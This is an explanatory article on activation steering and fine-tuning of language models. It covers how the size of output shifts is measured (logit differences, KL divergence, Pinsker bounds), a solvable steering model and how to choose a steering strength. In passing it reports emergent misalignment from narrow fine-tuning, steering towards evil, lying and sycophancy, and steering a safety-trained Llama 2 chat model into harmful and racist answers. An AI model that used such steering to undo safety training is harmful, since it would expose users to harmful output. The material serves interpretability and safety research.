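# Size of output distribution shifts from steering language models, and when steering produces extreme behaviour

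## How output distributions shift, and how the size of a shift is measured

A large language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To produce a response, software draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating until the response ends. The probabilities for a given prompt are the model's output distribution. This distribution can be over the next token or over whole responses, since the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

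Researchers can change how a trained model behaves, for instance to make it more honest or readier to admit that it does not know, by activation steering, which alters the model's internal state while it runs, or by fine-tuning, which continues its training. Both methods work by shifting the model's output distribution. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) points out that research on steering has focused more on which direction to steer in than on how strongly to steer. If steering is too weak, the intended behaviour does not appear, and if it is too strong, the model's performance collapses. Between those limits, it is an open question whether the size of a shift predicts what the model will do, and when steering along a single trait produces extreme or reversed behaviour. The answer depends a good deal on how size is measured.

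### From logits to probabilities, and two ways of moving them

The last step of a model produces a raw score, the logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

The sum runs over all tokens u. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between logits matter. If one token's logit exceeds another's by 2, the first token is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as the second, regardless of the other tokens' logits.

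Activation steering acts before that step. A model passes its input through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to a running internal state called the residual stream, which is a long vector h for each token. At a chosen layer, researchers replace h with h + αv, where v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. The usual way to compute v, called difference of means, is to average h over examples that show a trait and subtract the average over examples that do not. The model's weights don't change, and setting α to zero restores the original model.

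In the simplified model that Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse, the logits are a fixed linear function of h, so each logit changes in proportion to α. The probabilities don't change proportionally because softmax normalises them to sum to 1, and a single token's probability can rise and then fall as α grows. In a real model, the layers after the injection point may also transform the added vector nonlinearly.

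Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts them to make a set of reference responses more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable, often with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Unlike a steering vector, fine-tuning has no coefficient that can be set to zero to undo the change. It can also affect behaviour well beyond the training examples. In emergent misalignment, for example, training on a narrow kind of bad example produces broadly harmful behaviour.

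### Push, output shift and behaviour

Papers in this field use words such as "strength" and "magnitude" for three different quantities. The first is the size of the intervention, given by the steering strength α and the length of v, or by the number of training steps. The second is the size of the output shift, or how far the probabilities move. The third is the change in behaviour, usually measured as the difference in how often sampled responses show some trait. A larger intervention tends to produce a larger output shift, and a larger shift allows a larger change in behaviour, but these relationships vary too much for one quantity to serve as a measure of another.

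Steering strengths can't be compared directly across papers or models. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) multiplied an unscaled difference of means by numbers from −1.5 to 1.5. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) used a vector of length 1 and a normalising factor for each layer. On that scale, the greatest strength that left the text intact was between 0.008 and 0.06 for Gemma-3-4B, depending on the behaviour, and between 0.3 and 0.8 for Qwen2.5-7B. A strength of 0.1 would therefore be excessive for Gemma-3-4B but mild for Qwen2.5-7B.

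Expressing the push as a fraction of h does not solve this problem. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, did so for three models and still had to use a strength ten times smaller in Gemma-3-12B, where a push of one tenth of h moved the output distribution about a hundred times as far as they wanted. Even how the coefficient affects the size of the change to the activations depends on the steering method. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares three methods. The length of the change grew with the coefficient in one and stayed roughly constant in the other two.

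Training steps are no better as a common unit. In *TMS*, Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems. The first 500 steps raised its accuracy from 48.1% to 52.5%, while steps 2,000 to 5,000 added only 1.2 percentage points.

### Measures of the output shift

The simplest measure applies when a model has to choose between two answers. The logit difference is the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the answer that does not:

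m = z(shows the behaviour) − z(does not)

Tan and colleagues preferred the logit difference, m, which is the first answer's logit minus the second's, to the probability of the first answer. Without a softmax in between, m should respond more nearly in proportion to a change in the activations. If all other tokens are ignored, the probability of the first answer is 1/(1 + e^(−m)), so both measures give the same ordering. The weakness of the logit difference is that it ignores those other tokens. If both answers start at 40% and strong steering takes them to 4% and 1%, the logit difference rises from 0 to about 1.4, which looks like a success even though the model now gives neither answer 95% of the time.

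Total variation distance takes in the whole distribution. It is the largest difference in probability that the old and new distributions give to any one event A:

TV = max_A |new(A) − old(A)| = ½ Σ_y |new(y) − old(y)|

Its value lies between 0 and 1, and no behaviour, however defined, has changed in probability by more than that value. It does not identify which behaviour changed, and nobody can compute it exactly over whole responses because there are far too many possible responses.

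Most papers therefore report the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, in units called nats:

KL(new‖old) = Σ_y new(y) ln[new(y)/old(y)]

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over outputs drawn from the new distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. Averaging the log ratio over sampled outputs gives a noisy estimate. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) notes that the log ratio for an individual text can be negative, even though the true KL never is.

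KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. KL(new‖old) weights outputs by how often the changed model produces them, so it grows large when that model writes things the original would hardly ever have written. KL(old‖new) weights them by how often the original produces them, so it grows large when the changed model almost never produces something the original often did. Sadeghi and Becker report KL(old‖new), as does *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026), which also divides it by the size of the steering effect. Work on fine-tuning mostly uses KL(new‖old). For example, *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), on reinforcement learning, estimates the KL of the trained model from its reference model, using text that the trained model has written.

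In either order, KL does not show which outputs changed. It also gives little weight to events that stay rare. If a disastrous act goes from one response in a million to one in a thousand, and all other responses keep their relative probabilities, KL(new‖old) is only about 0.006 nats. KL can also be small when common options change rank, so *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) reports changes in token ranking alongside it.

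### Measures of behaviour

The behaviour rate is the share of sampled responses that a judge, usually another language model, or a fixed rule counts as showing the behaviour:

behaviour rate = responses that show the behaviour / responses sampled

Plotting the rate of a behaviour against steering strength gives a dose-response curve. The rate depends on the judge's threshold, and it counts faint and flagrant instances equally. To capture differences in degree, Ong and colleagues had a judge model score each response from 1 to 4 on each of 67 behaviours. A second judge from another model family largely agreed with the first on a subset, with a rank correlation of 0.93. This agreement is stronger evidence that the scores are consistent than that they are correct.

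Coherence is a judge's score for whether a response is readable and answers the question, regardless of the values it expresses. The score is averaged over responses. Some papers use an automatic substitute, commonly the cross-entropy of the steered text under the unsteered model, which is the average of −ln p(token) over the tokens of the response, or the exponential of that average, called perplexity. Both measure how unlikely the text is under the unsteered model. Neither replaces reading the text, because a clear answer that expresses unusual values can be unlikely, and a phrase repeated endlessly can be very easy to predict.

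Headroom is how far a behaviour rate can still rise above its starting value:

headroom = 1 − starting rate

A behaviour that already appears in 95% of responses can rise by at most five percentage points, however strong the steering. A low starting rate does not by itself make a rise likely, because the prompts must also give the model an opportunity to show the behaviour. For example, steering towards refusal may not change the responses to a set of harmless cooking questions. Ong and colleagues therefore tested each steering vector on six sets of prompts, from ambiguous requests to borderline harmful ones.

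### One logit shift from several starting points

When a question has two possible answers, one of which shows the behaviour of interest, steering that adds δ to the logit difference in favour of that answer multiplies the odds of the behaviour, p/(1 − p), by e^δ. For δ = 2, that factor is 7.4. A probability of 1% then rises to about 7% (the odds go from 0.0101 to 0.0746), and a probability of 50% rises to about 88% (the odds go from 1 to 7.4).

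| Before | Logit shift | After | Total variation | KL(new‖old) | KL(old‖new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +2 | 6.9% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 50% | +2 | 88.1% | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 50% | −2 | 11.9% | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 99% | +2 | 99.9% | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.01 |

The same shift in logits changes the probability of the behaviour by 6 percentage points, 38 points or less than one point, depending on the starting probability. The change in the last row is small because the probability had little room to rise, but in the first row it rose by only 6 of a possible 99 points. How close the two answers were to equally likely matters more than the room left to rise. For small δ, the change in probability is roughly p(1 − p)δ, where p is the starting probability. This change is largest when p is 50% and shrinks as p approaches 0% or 100%.

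The second and third rows have the same value on every measure of size, but the behaviour moves in opposite directions, so no measure of the output shift that ignores direction could distinguish them.

The assumption that steering adds to the log-odds is a simplification, but it has some empirical support. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models the log-odds of one concept over another as the sum of a constant, a term that grows with the number of examples in the prompt, and a term proportional to the steering magnitude. The paper reports that this formula is highly predictive of the joint effect of examples and steering. According to the formula, strong steering can have the same effect as a number of examples, and the behaviour switches where the sum crosses zero.

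For a small push δ, the same algebra gives a KL of roughly p(1 − p)δ²/2 in the two-answer case, so doubling the push doubles the change in probability but quadruples the KL. The square root of the KL is therefore a better scale for comparing small pushes, and Sadeghi and Becker use it to estimate effects between the strengths they tested.

Sadeghi and Becker also tested, in real models, how much the effects of steering can differ when the size of the output shift is fixed. They compared steering vectors at the same KL, measured on neutral sentences unrelated to the task. In one experiment, models answered factual questions and were allowed to say "I don't know". A wrong answer counted as uncertain if the model repeated it in at most two of five further samples, and as confident if it did so in at least four. Steering towards "unknown" raised abstentions on the uncertain errors by 44, 30 and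 18 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. A random direction with the same KL raised them by 7, 9 and 1 points, so most of the effect depended on the vector's direction.

On the confident errors, steering towards "unknown" gained only 5, 4 and 2 points. The model had not abstained on any of these questions before steering, so abstentions had full room to rise in both groups. The most likely explanation is the one in the table, that answers close to a tie change first. The random direction also moved uncertain answers more than confident ones. The paper acknowledges that equal KL on neutral sentences does not guarantee equal KL on the questions, so some of the chosen direction's advantage throughout this comparison may come from a larger shift on the questions.

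### What a small KL guarantees

KL does set a limit on how much any behaviour can change. The proof takes two steps. Sort all possible responses into those that show the behaviour and those that do not, and let p be the old probability of the first group and q the new one. Sorting throws information away, and it cannot increase the KL; *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) gives the general inequality, which follows from the log-sum inequality of information theory. The KL over whole responses is therefore at least as large as the KL over the two groups:

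KL(new‖old) ≥ q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

Now hold p fixed and let q vary. The right-hand side is zero at q = p, and so is its slope. Its second derivative is 1/[q(1 − q)], which is never less than 4, because q(1 − q) never exceeds ¼. A curve that starts flat at zero and bends upwards at least that fast lies on or above 2(q − p)². Rearranging gives Pinsker's inequality:

|q − p| ≤ √(KL/2)

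In the example above, the limit is 0.40 for the shift from 50%, where the actual change was 0.38, and 0.20 for the shift from 1%, where the actual change was 0.06. The limit is nearly exact around 50% and loose for rare behaviours. It holds for either order of the KL, because the size of the change does not depend on the order, so one can use whichever KL value is smaller.

Khan and colleagues state a weaker version of this bound in their account of why fine-tuned models lose old skills. Their theorem is correct, but it limits the change in any score between 0 and 1 to √(2·KL), which is twice as large as it needs to be. The extra factor of two arises because the proof bounds the change in score by twice the total variation distance. This is necessary for scores from −1 to 1, but the total variation distance itself is enough for scores from 0 to 1.

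Neither constant helps much once responses become long. The KL between two models over whole responses is a sum over positions:

KL(response) = Σ_t E[KL(next token at position t)]

The KL divergence over a whole text is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, with the expectation taken over the preceding text as written by the first model in the KL. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) states this formula for fine-tuned models, and it also holds for steered ones. By Pinsker's inequality, no probability can change by more than √(KL/2), so a small shift of 0.01 nats per token can change a probability at a single token by at most 7 percentage points. Over 500 tokens, the shift adds up to 5 nats and the bound rises to about 1.6. Since no probability can change by more than 1, the bound is uninformative from 2 nats onward, which this shift reaches after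 200 tokens. With the constant used by Khan and colleagues, the bound becomes uninformative after 50 tokens.

The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which is sharper for large KL, also gives almost no guarantee at 5 nats. It limits the change in a behaviour's probability to √(1 − e^(−KL)), which is 0.997 at that KL. Raising a behaviour from 1% to 99% of responses requires only about 4.5 nats in total, or an average of 0.009 nats per token over 500 tokens. Behaviour can therefore reverse almost completely even when the shift at each token looks negligible.

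A large KL divergence can also occur without any important change in behaviour. If a model switches from American to British spelling, every affected word adds to the KL divergence, but a judge looking for dishonesty would find nothing new.

In the main experiments of Sadeghi and Becker, the output shift was fixed at a KL divergence of between 0.0013 and 0.0028 nats, measured at one next token after each neutral sentence. If a shift of 0.002 nats held at every token of a 500-token response, the total would be 1 nat, and the frequency of a behaviour could change by at most 71 percentage points. The true total could be higher or lower because it depends on the text the steered model writes, which may lead into passages where the steered and unsteered models differ more.

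### When probabilities move and the samples look the same

Sampled responses may look the same before and after steering even though the probabilities have moved. One reason is greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so a behaviour that rises from 1% to 7%, or even to 49%, never appears. Conversely, a shift from 51–49 to 49–51 between two answers flips the greedy output at a KL of less than 0.001 nats. Sadeghi and Becker note that the gap in log-probability between the true answer and the best false one, which their truthfulness tests record, can move without changing which answer the model gives.

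Random sampling does not always reveal the shift either. Ong and colleagues used two common sampling settings: a temperature of 0.8, which divides all logits by 0.8 and so favours the most probable tokens, and a top-p of 0.95, which then keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach 95%. In the two-answer example, after the rarer answer has shifted from 1% to 7%, the temperature setting cuts it to just under 4%. The other answer alone then exceeds 95%, so top-p sampling discards the rarer one. The behaviour rate is zero before and after the shift, although the odds of the rarer answer have risen more than sevenfold.

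Small samples also hide shifts. If a behaviour occurs in 7% of responses, a sample of twenty contains no instance of it about 24% of the time. Sadeghi and Becker had the same problem when they sorted questions by whether any of the model's answers was right. Five samples miss a correct answer 77% of the time when it has a 5% chance of appearing in each sample, and 44% of the time when it has a 15% chance. Reading the probabilities directly avoids this noise, but this is usually impossible for open-ended text because the behaviour must be identifiable from a few known tokens, such as the letters of a multiple-choice question.

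### Extreme behaviour and breakdown

Extreme behaviour here means a coherent response that is more intense than what a moderate push produces, or different in kind. For example, if researchers steer a model towards caution, a moderate push might add warnings to its advice. If a stronger push made the model refuse, in clear sentences, to explain how to boil an egg, that would be extreme behaviour. If it made the model repeat the word "careful" until it reached its output limit, that would be breakdown, which is the loss of coherence under a strong push. Breakdown can also take the form of fragments or near-empty text.

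KL divergence cannot distinguish extreme behaviour from incoherent text, since both are far from what the original model would write. A behaviour rate can also mislead. A judge may count repetitive text as showing the trait because it contains the right words, or as not showing it because it contains no argument. The dose-response curve will then seem to rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the trait. A claim that steering produced extreme behaviour therefore needs a coherence score for the same responses.

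For each steering vector, Ong and colleagues first found the widest range of strengths at which every sampled response passed two checks. Its perplexity under the unsteered model could rise by at most 20%, and its share of non-repeated content had to be at least 0.3. The second check catches repetitive loops that the perplexity check might miss. Within these limits, the judged scores changed nearly linearly with steering strength. A statistical test detected curvature in 12% to 23% of cases across the three models, compared with the 5% expected by chance, but the curvature was slight. A coherent response can fail the perplexity check simply because the unsteered model would rarely have given it.

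## Steering strength in a solvable model and in eleven language models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out the effect of steering strength in a model simple enough to solve with algebra, then looked for the same effects in eleven real language models. The solution gives the full output distribution at every strength. It shows why strong steering doesn't simply amplify the effects of weak steering, and how quickly the model's predictions get worse as strength increases.

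### The simplified model

In this model, concepts are equal-sized sets of tokens, and every token belongs to exactly one concept. In the paper's example, the vocabulary has nine tokens and three concepts: lower-case letters, upper-case letters and Greek letters. A context, meaning the text so far, contains tokens of only one concept, although the next token may come from another. Each token z has probability a_z after any context of its own concept and a smaller probability b_z after any other context. For instance, "e" is more likely after "languag" than after "LANGUAG".

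The model stores one vector h for each context and multiplies it by a matrix W to get the logits. No layers compute h from the tokens, so training can set it freely. Theorists use this "unconstrained features model" as a stand-in for a network large enough to fit any data. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also assume perfect training, so the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the training data. A small version they trained reached a loss of 1.3318, close to the theoretical minimum of 1.3317. The assumption is realistic for data this simple but idealised for a real language model.

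The steering vector v is the difference in means between positive contexts, which belong to the target concept, and an equal number of negative contexts, which do not.

### How steering reweights tokens

Replacing h with h + αv adds αWv to the logits. Because the model is linear, Wv is simply the average logits on the positive contexts minus the average logits on the negative ones. Under perfect training, each logit equals the logarithm of the token's probability plus a constant that all tokens in that context share. Such constants have no effect after the softmax. Steering therefore adds αM(z) to the logit of token z, where

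M(z) = mean of ln p(z | context) over positive contexts − mean of ln p(z | context) over negative contexts

Applying the softmax gives the steered probabilities:

p_α(z) = p(z) exp(αM(z)) / Σ_u p(u) exp(αM(u))

Here p(z) is the probability of z in the current context before steering. Steering multiplies each token's probability by a factor that depends exponentially on α, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Statisticians call this exponential tilting.

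M(z) measures how well a token distinguishes positive contexts from negative ones. For a token of the target concept, it is ln(a_z/b_z), which is always positive. For any other token, it is −s·ln(a_z/b_z), where s is the share of negative contexts that belong to that token's concept. If none do, M = 0 and the token loses probability only because other tokens gain it. The choice of negative contexts therefore determines which concepts steering suppresses directly.

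Differentiating the formula shows what happens as α grows:

dp_α(z)/dα = p_α(z) · [M(z) − average of M under p_α]

As steering strength increases, a token gains probability while its M is above the current average. But the average also rises, at a rate equal to the variance of M, because steering moves probability towards tokens with high M. For most tokens, the average eventually passes their M, and they then lose probability. Taimeskhanov and colleagues call this rise and fall a "bump". Tokens outside the target concept always peak at a lower strength than tokens inside it. Only the tokens with the highest M gain probability at every strength, and only those with the lowest M lose it at every strength.

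### A three-token example

Suppose researchers steer a model towards anger, and the text so far is "He was". The next token can be "murderous" (probability 0.05, M = 2), "annoyed" (probability 0.15, M = 1) or "calm" (probability 0.80, M = 0). The first two belong to the target concept. At α = 1 their weights are 0.05·e² = 0.37 and 0.15·e = 0.41, while "calm" keeps its weight of 0.80. Dividing each weight by the total of 1.58 gives the second row of the table.

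| α | "annoyed" (M = 1) | "murderous" (M = 2) | "calm" (M = 0) | Whole concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The probability of "annoyed" follows the bump. It peaks at 0.27 when α is about 1.4, where "murderous" and "calm" are equally likely and the average of M is exactly 1. It then declines, even though "annoyed" belongs to the concept that the steering promotes. The odds of "murderous" against "annoyed" are e^α/3, so they rise from 1:3 before steering to about 18:1 at α = 4.

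The probability of the whole concept never falls. Its log-odds rise at a rate equal to the average M inside the concept minus the average M outside it, and this difference is always positive for the target concept. The probability follows only a roughly sigmoid (S-shaped) curve because the rate changes with α, growing from 1.25 towards 2 in this example.

A dose-response curve can level off while the behaviour it counts is still becoming more extreme. From α = 2 to α = 4, the rate of angry words rises from 83% to 99%, while "murderous" goes from 59% to 94%.

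However, "extreme" here describes only tokens with a high M, which are many times more common in positive contexts than in negative ones. A word that rises from one in a million in negative contexts to one in ten thousand in positive ones has M = 4.6, while a word that rises from 2% to 20% has M = 2.3. Strong enough steering will favour the rarer word, whether or not it is more severe.

If a concept other than the target contains none of the tokens with the highest or lowest M, its probability goes to zero under a very strong push in either direction. The paper's commentary describes such concepts as returning to their unsteered value, but this does not match the paper's formula.

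### The cost of steering, and the limit of a very strong push

To measure damage to the model as a whole, Taimeskhanov and colleagues calculate cross-entropy on the training data rather than on steered text. For small α they prove that steering raises it by approximately

½ · Var(M) · α²

where the variance is taken over the model's unsteered next-token probabilities and then averaged over contexts. The proof expands the loss around α = 0. A perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible loss, so the slope there is zero, and the second derivative turns out to be the variance of M. Since the data follow the unsteered distribution exactly, the rise in cross-entropy in this model is the same quantity as KL(old‖new), averaged over contexts. The theorem is therefore also a formula for the size of the output shift.

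In the three-token example, the variance of M is 0.2875, so the formula gives 0.144α². At α = 0.1 this is 0.00144 nats, close to the true value of 0.00149. At α = 1 it is 0.14 nats, but the true value is 0.21.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily degrades performance, but this conclusion depends on perfect training. If a real model gives medical words too little probability on medical text, the slope of the loss at zero steering strength is not zero for that text, and steering slightly towards medicine could lower the loss.

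In the simplified model the loss keeps rising as α grows. In a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, it levels off. A transformer normalises the residual stream before each layer reads it and again before computing the logits, which rescales the vector to a standard length. The added vector αv travels along the residual stream to the end, while each later layer adds an output of limited size, because its input is always normalised. When α is very large, αv dwarfs everything else in the stream. The final normalisation then removes its length and leaves only its direction:

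logits → W · LN(v) as α → ∞

LN is the normalisation step. The expression contains nothing from the prompt, so it exactly describes one form of breakdown, in which the model gives the same next-token probabilities whatever the user asked. Once the output no longer depends on the prompt, doubling α, which sets the size of the push, changes the output almost not at all.

### Tests on real models

The eleven models range from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen3-8B, and include models from the GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 2 and Mistral families. Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered them towards twelve concepts, including evil, joy, lying, sycophancy, mathematics and medicine. For each concept, the positive examples were 500 texts expressing it, written by Gemma 3 12B. The negative examples were either 500 texts expressing the opposite or 500 texts that the model to be steered had generated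 from an empty prompt. Most experiments added the steering vector at a single layer, to every token of the prompt.

To look for the bump, they tracked the tokens that were most probable at α = 200. Most of these tokens rose in probability and then fell, while a few kept rising. With steering at middle or late layers, the tokens were mostly related to the concept, such as "horrifying", "murderous" and "deadly" for evil. At early layers, they were often unrelated.

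These results are better evidence for the shape of the curves than for M as a predictor of which token dominates. The dominant tokens had the most extreme M when the researchers calculated it at the final layer, but generally not when they calculated it at intermediate layers. The researchers also selected tokens by their probability at α = 200, which left most of the vocabulary unexamined.

There is better evidence that a quantity like M predicts how far a given token moves. In the simplified model, passing the steering vector through the output matrix gives M. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) did this with real steering vectors and compared the target token's resulting score with the actual rise in its probability. The rank correlation was 0.73 to 0.84 in three models.

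For whole concepts, Taimeskhanov and colleagues sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength, or 384 completions in all. Gemma 3 12B judged whether each one expressed the concept. The curves were mostly sigmoidal, and the paper's appendix describes the prediction as "more often true than false". The exceptions had several sources:

- Steering at early layers gave erratic curves, and Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models.
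- Harder concepts such as lying gave less regular curves than easier ones such as joy.
- At some strengths the most probable token was a full stop or a dash, and the text degenerated.
- When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the rate rose, dipped and rose again.

They traced the dip, which looked like a reversal in the effect of steering, largely to measurement error by the judge. At low strengths the model produced words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge counted as evil. Most of the early rise disappeared after they gave the judge examples of related words that should not count.

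The sigmoid also doesn't show whether the text is coherent. The judge's instructions were to answer yes if the text contained any word linked to the concept, even if the text made no sense, so a rate near 100% is compatible with text that has lost all coherence.

The cross-entropy predictions held up best. On a million tokens of web text, every model's cross-entropy followed a U-shaped curve around α = 0 and levelled off at large strengths. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, also fell as steering towards evil became stronger.

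### What the token-set assumption leaves out

Few behaviours correspond to a set of words. The same words can be a lie or a true statement, depending on the facts. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered models towards lying, the most probable tokens included "absurd", "thieves" and "truth". People might use these words to talk about lying, so their appearance does not show that the model lied.

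The theory also covers only a single next token. In a real response, each token becomes part of the context for the next, so an angry word early on can change everything that follows. The theory assumes that each context contains a single concept, so it does not cover prompts where two traits conflict, such as honesty and kindness. Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is unrealistic and leave mixed contexts to future work. Their analysis explains how strong steering can make a model's vocabulary more extreme, but not how it could lead to a coherent extreme act that unfolds over many sentences.

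### Linear gains and quadratic costs

An earlier analysis does not need concepts to be sets of tokens. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, define alignment, B, as the probability of answers that show a desired behaviour minus the probability of answers that do not. It runs from −1 to +1. They steer by adding vectors of equal length r to several layers, and assume that the combined effect on the last layer separates the two kinds of answer by a clear margin. They then prove that

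B(r) ≥ tanh(κr + arctanh B₀)

where B₀ is the alignment before steering, and κ depends on the margin and on how far each unit of r moves the last layer. Since arctanh B is half the log-odds of the desired behaviour, the theorem means that every unit of r adds at least 2κ to the log-odds. The bound is nearly linear in the middle of its range. If B₀ is close to −1, it hardly moves until r is large. The nearly linear scores that Ong and colleagues found within their coherence limits would fit the middle part of such a curve.

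Helpfulness, in their definition, is the probability of a correct answer to an unrelated question. They assume that steering moves the logits of the leading answers to such a question up and down at random. These movements do not cancel out. Raising one wrong answer's logit by x adds more weight than lowering another's by x removes, because the average of e^x and e^(−x) is about 1 + x²/2. The damage therefore grows with the square of r:

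helpfulness ≤ P₀ / [P₀ + (1 − P₀) · c · (1 + kr²)]

P₀ is the probability of a correct answer before steering, k sets how fast the damage grows, and c is a factor below 1 that loosens the bound.

This is only an upper limit, and it is loose when steering is weak. In the paper's results, c is at most about 0.5. With c = 0.5, a question that the model answers correctly half the time has a limit of 67% before any steering. Using the paper's fitted values for k, the limit falls to 50% only when r reaches a value between about 2 and 4. The theorem alone does not prove that weaker steering reduces the model's accuracy on such a question.

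Wolf and colleagues tested both predictions on Llama 2 13B. They steered the pretrained model towards harmless and non-racist answers, and the chat version, which had already had safety training, towards harmful and racist ones. In all four cases r = 2.5 was enough to change the sign of B, and the curves resembled a hyperbolic tangent. The probability of correct answers on MMLU questions roughly followed a parabola that peaked near r = 0, and had fallen only moderately at r = 2.5. Fitting the curves gave κ between 0.5 and 3, while direct measurements in the last layer gave 0.1 to 0.4. B therefore rose more steeply than the measured κ implied, which is consistent with the theory because it gives a lower bound. The experiments support the shape of the relationship, but the measured κ could not have been used to choose a steering strength.

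In both theories, performance loss grows with the square of steering strength when the push is small, but for different reasons. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive this from the fact that a perfectly trained model cannot improve, and Wolf and colleagues derive it from random disturbance of unrelated answers. In both, halving a small push halves the gain and cuts the loss to a quarter, which favours weak steering wherever it is enough to change the behaviour.

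### Behaviour change and the square root of KL

With two possible answers, a small push changes behaviour in proportion to the square root of KL. The formulas above extend this relation to any number of outputs. Let C be the set of outputs that count as showing the behaviour, and p their total probability before steering. Summing the derivative of p_α(z) over C gives

Δp ≈ α · Cov(C, M)

where Cov(C, M) is the covariance between M and a variable that equals 1 for outputs in C and 0 for all others. The KL, in either order, is approximately ½α²·Var(M). Eliminating α leaves

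Δp ≈ ρ · √(2p(1 − p) · KL)

where ρ is the correlation between M and membership of C.

In the three-token example, p is 0.2 and ρ is 0.93. At α = 0.1, the KL is 0.0015 nats and the concept gains 2.1 percentage points, close to the 2.0 that the formula predicts. Doubling α to 0.2 makes the KL about four times as large and the gain about twice as large, at 4.4 points.

This relation holds without the token-set assumption. For any smooth change to a distribution, including one over whole responses, the rate at which each output's log-probability changes can replace M. Fine-tuning researchers use the same square root, commonly plotting reward against √KL.

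The formula depends on the starting probability p, the size of the shift, and ρ, which measures how much of the shift bears on the behaviour. When p is 50% and ρ is 1, the formula becomes √(KL/2), the largest change that Pinsker's inequality allows. A shift of the same size barely changes how often the behaviour occurs when ρ is close to zero, and makes the behaviour rarer when ρ is negative.

The relation fails for large pushes. At α = 4 in the example, KL(old‖new) is 4.1 nats, and the formula predicts a rise of 106 percentage points.

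### Choosing a strength

Taimeskhanov and colleagues propose choosing α in two steps. The first is to find the largest strength at which the model still works, before probability collapses onto a few tokens or the output stops depending on the prompt. The second is to search the narrower range below that limit for the strength that makes the concept most frequent while keeping the rise in cross-entropy within a chosen threshold. Because the strength at which a token's probability peaks differs between contexts, they also suggest that α should ideally vary with the prompt.

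Another approach is to fix the output shift and calculate the strength from it. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025) did this in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* to make models reason more briefly. Their steering vector is the average difference between activations on concise and verbose solutions to the same 50 problems. They limit KL(old‖new) to ε = 0.001 nats at each next token and derive the strength as follows.

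1. If steering changes the vector of logits by Δz, the KL is at most ¼‖Δz‖², where ‖Δz‖ is the length of that vector. This holds for any softmax, because the second derivative of its normalising term is never larger than ½ in any direction, and integrating it contributes another factor of ½.
2. For a small push, ‖Δz‖ is approximately αa, where a is the amount by which one unit of steering moves the logits.
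3. Setting ¼α²a² equal to ε gives a maximum strength of α = 2√ε/a.

A further correction lowers the strength when the logits respond nonlinearly.

With ε = 0.001, the logit vector can move a distance of at most 0.063, which changes the odds between any two tokens by at most 9%. Yet on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the average reasoning length of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell from 3,984 tokens to 1,543, while its accuracy went from 88.8% to 89.0%. The effect is large because the responses are long, and 0.001 nats per token adds up to about 4 nats over 3,984 tokens.

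In practice the limit is an estimate, although Azizi and colleagues describe it as provable. They set a to its median over the 50 calibration examples, so for about half of them the logits are more sensitive than the rule assumes. If a is twice the median, the limit on KL is four times too low. But the inequality in the first step is often very loose. In the three-token example it would limit α to 0.028, whereas the true KL doesn't reach 0.001 nats until α is about 0.08.

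They also increased the strength gradually on MATH500 and found that accuracy began to fall at a strength close to the one their rule had selected. This is encouraging, but they tested only one model on one benchmark, and the result depends on the budget ε, which they chose. A budget of 0.004 nats would have roughly doubled the selected strength.

Billa's "steering efficiency" compares the intended effect of steering with its side effects, which neither method does. It divides the rise in the target token's probability by the KL on 50 unrelated prompts. In Gemma-2-2B, steering towards a particular answer in sequence problems such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday" had an efficiency of 1.31 at layer 24 and 0.000 at layer 13, the middle of the network. For arithmetic, the values were 0.84 and 0.094. The choice of layer therefore mattered a great deal for these tasks, and steering in the middle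 layers is a common default.

The ratio is useful for comparing layers or steering vectors, but not for choosing a strength. For small pushes, the gain is proportional to α and the KL to α², so the ratio is proportional to 1/α. Maximising it would therefore favour steering so weak that the behaviour hardly changes. Dividing the gain by the square root of the KL would remove this dependence on α.

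## Logit shifts on two-choice questions, and why averages mislead

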